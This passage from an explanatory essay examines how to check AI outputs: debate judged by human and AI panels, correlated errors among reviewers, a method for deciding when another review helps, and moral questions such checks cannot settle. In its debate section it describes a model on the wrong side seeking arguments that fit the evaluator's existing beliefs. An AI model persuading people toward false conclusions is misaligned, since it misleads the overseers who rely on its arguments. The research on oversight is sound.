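Discussion after the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. For AI judges, the effect depended on whether the panel mixed different models. Carro and colleagues gave some judges true background beliefs and others false ones, and let panels of seven discuss each debate. Mixed panels improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a fall that could be chance. On the Sonnet panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%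 of the time. On the mixed panels, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Judges whose errors correlate add little information when they vote, and these results suggest that discussion among them can even lose information.

Debate relies more on the evaluator's own judgement than the other checks do. She still has to recognize a good objection, even though she no longer has to think of it herself. If one model counts recoveries and the other points to the bottom row of the table, she may see her mistake. But the model on the wrong side will search for an argument that fits her existing beliefs, and a false argument about coins made some of Stich and Nisbett's acquaintances doubt a correct rule.

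### Quality control when reviewers share a bias

Companies that collect many human or AI judgements often send an answer to more reviewers until they are confident in it. This can go wrong if the reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers are right, 200 contain errors that reviewers usually notice, and 100 contain errors that the reviewers share. Each reviewer passes 90% of the right answers, 90% of those with shared errors and 10% of the other wrong answers. A company that treats the reviews as independent will calculate the figures in the second column below.

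| Reviewers who all passed the answer | Chance it is right, if reviews were independent | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 93.4% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 87.5% |

The actual chance cannot rise above 700/800, or 87.5%, because reviewers pass the right answers and the shared errors equally often. After two or three reviews, more reviews of the same kind waste money.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, propose a method that tracks both the possibility that an answer is right and the possibility that a common bias supports it. After each review, the method compares the downsides and likely benefits of accepting the answer, asking for another review, getting a fresh answer, sending the question to a final arbiter or leaving it unresolved. A fresh answer can help where another review can't. For example, if reviewers tend to approve whatever is longer or comes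 first, someone who answers without seeing the earlier answer may avoid that bias. But someone who counts recoveries will give the same wrong answer whether or not they see the earlier one.

The improvements were modest. When shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, the method reduced the combined penalty for errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with a method that estimated correctness and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead reduced the penalty by 10.05% compared with looking only one step ahead.

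The method is optimal only if its users know how common each bias is and how it affects reviewers. In the example, they would have to know about the 100 shared errors. They couldn't learn that number from the reviewers' agreement alone, but they could estimate it by checking a random sample of accepted answers against calculations or later outcomes. The method can use a small amount of ground truth to assess many answers, as long as some of it comes from outside the panel.

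### Questions that none of these checks settles

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients who need it, and a model recommends giving it to the one more likely to survive with it rather than the one who has waited longer. We can judge the model's survival estimates by the accuracy of its past forecasts, and a proof checker could confirm that the recommendation follows from those estimates and the principle that doctors should save as many lives as possible. Neither check can show that this principle matters more than fairness to the patient who has waited longer. The outcome can't show this either, because whether the chosen patient survives is evidence only about the forecast.

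Consistency tests can reveal a little more. The evaluator can change the patients' incomes and see whether the recommendation changes, which it shouldn't under the model's stated principle. She can also ask whether doctors should take a ventilator from someone who is already using it whenever a new patient has a better chance. The principle seems to require this, but many people would refuse. She then has to decide for herself whether to reject the principle, add an exception or accept the conclusion.

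The other checks require knowing the right answers in advance. Researchers can plant an invalid step in a moral argument, but they can't plant a false moral principle and score people on finding it unless they have already settled which principles are false. Two models debating the ventilator case might raise points the evaluator had missed. But when Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate, the researchers could measure this only because they already knew which claims were true.

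The same is true of much of philosophy, including the dispute over what justifies a rule of inference. A model could defend either Goodman's answer or Stich's without an invalid step, so an evaluator choosing between the two arguments would again have to rely on her own judgement.
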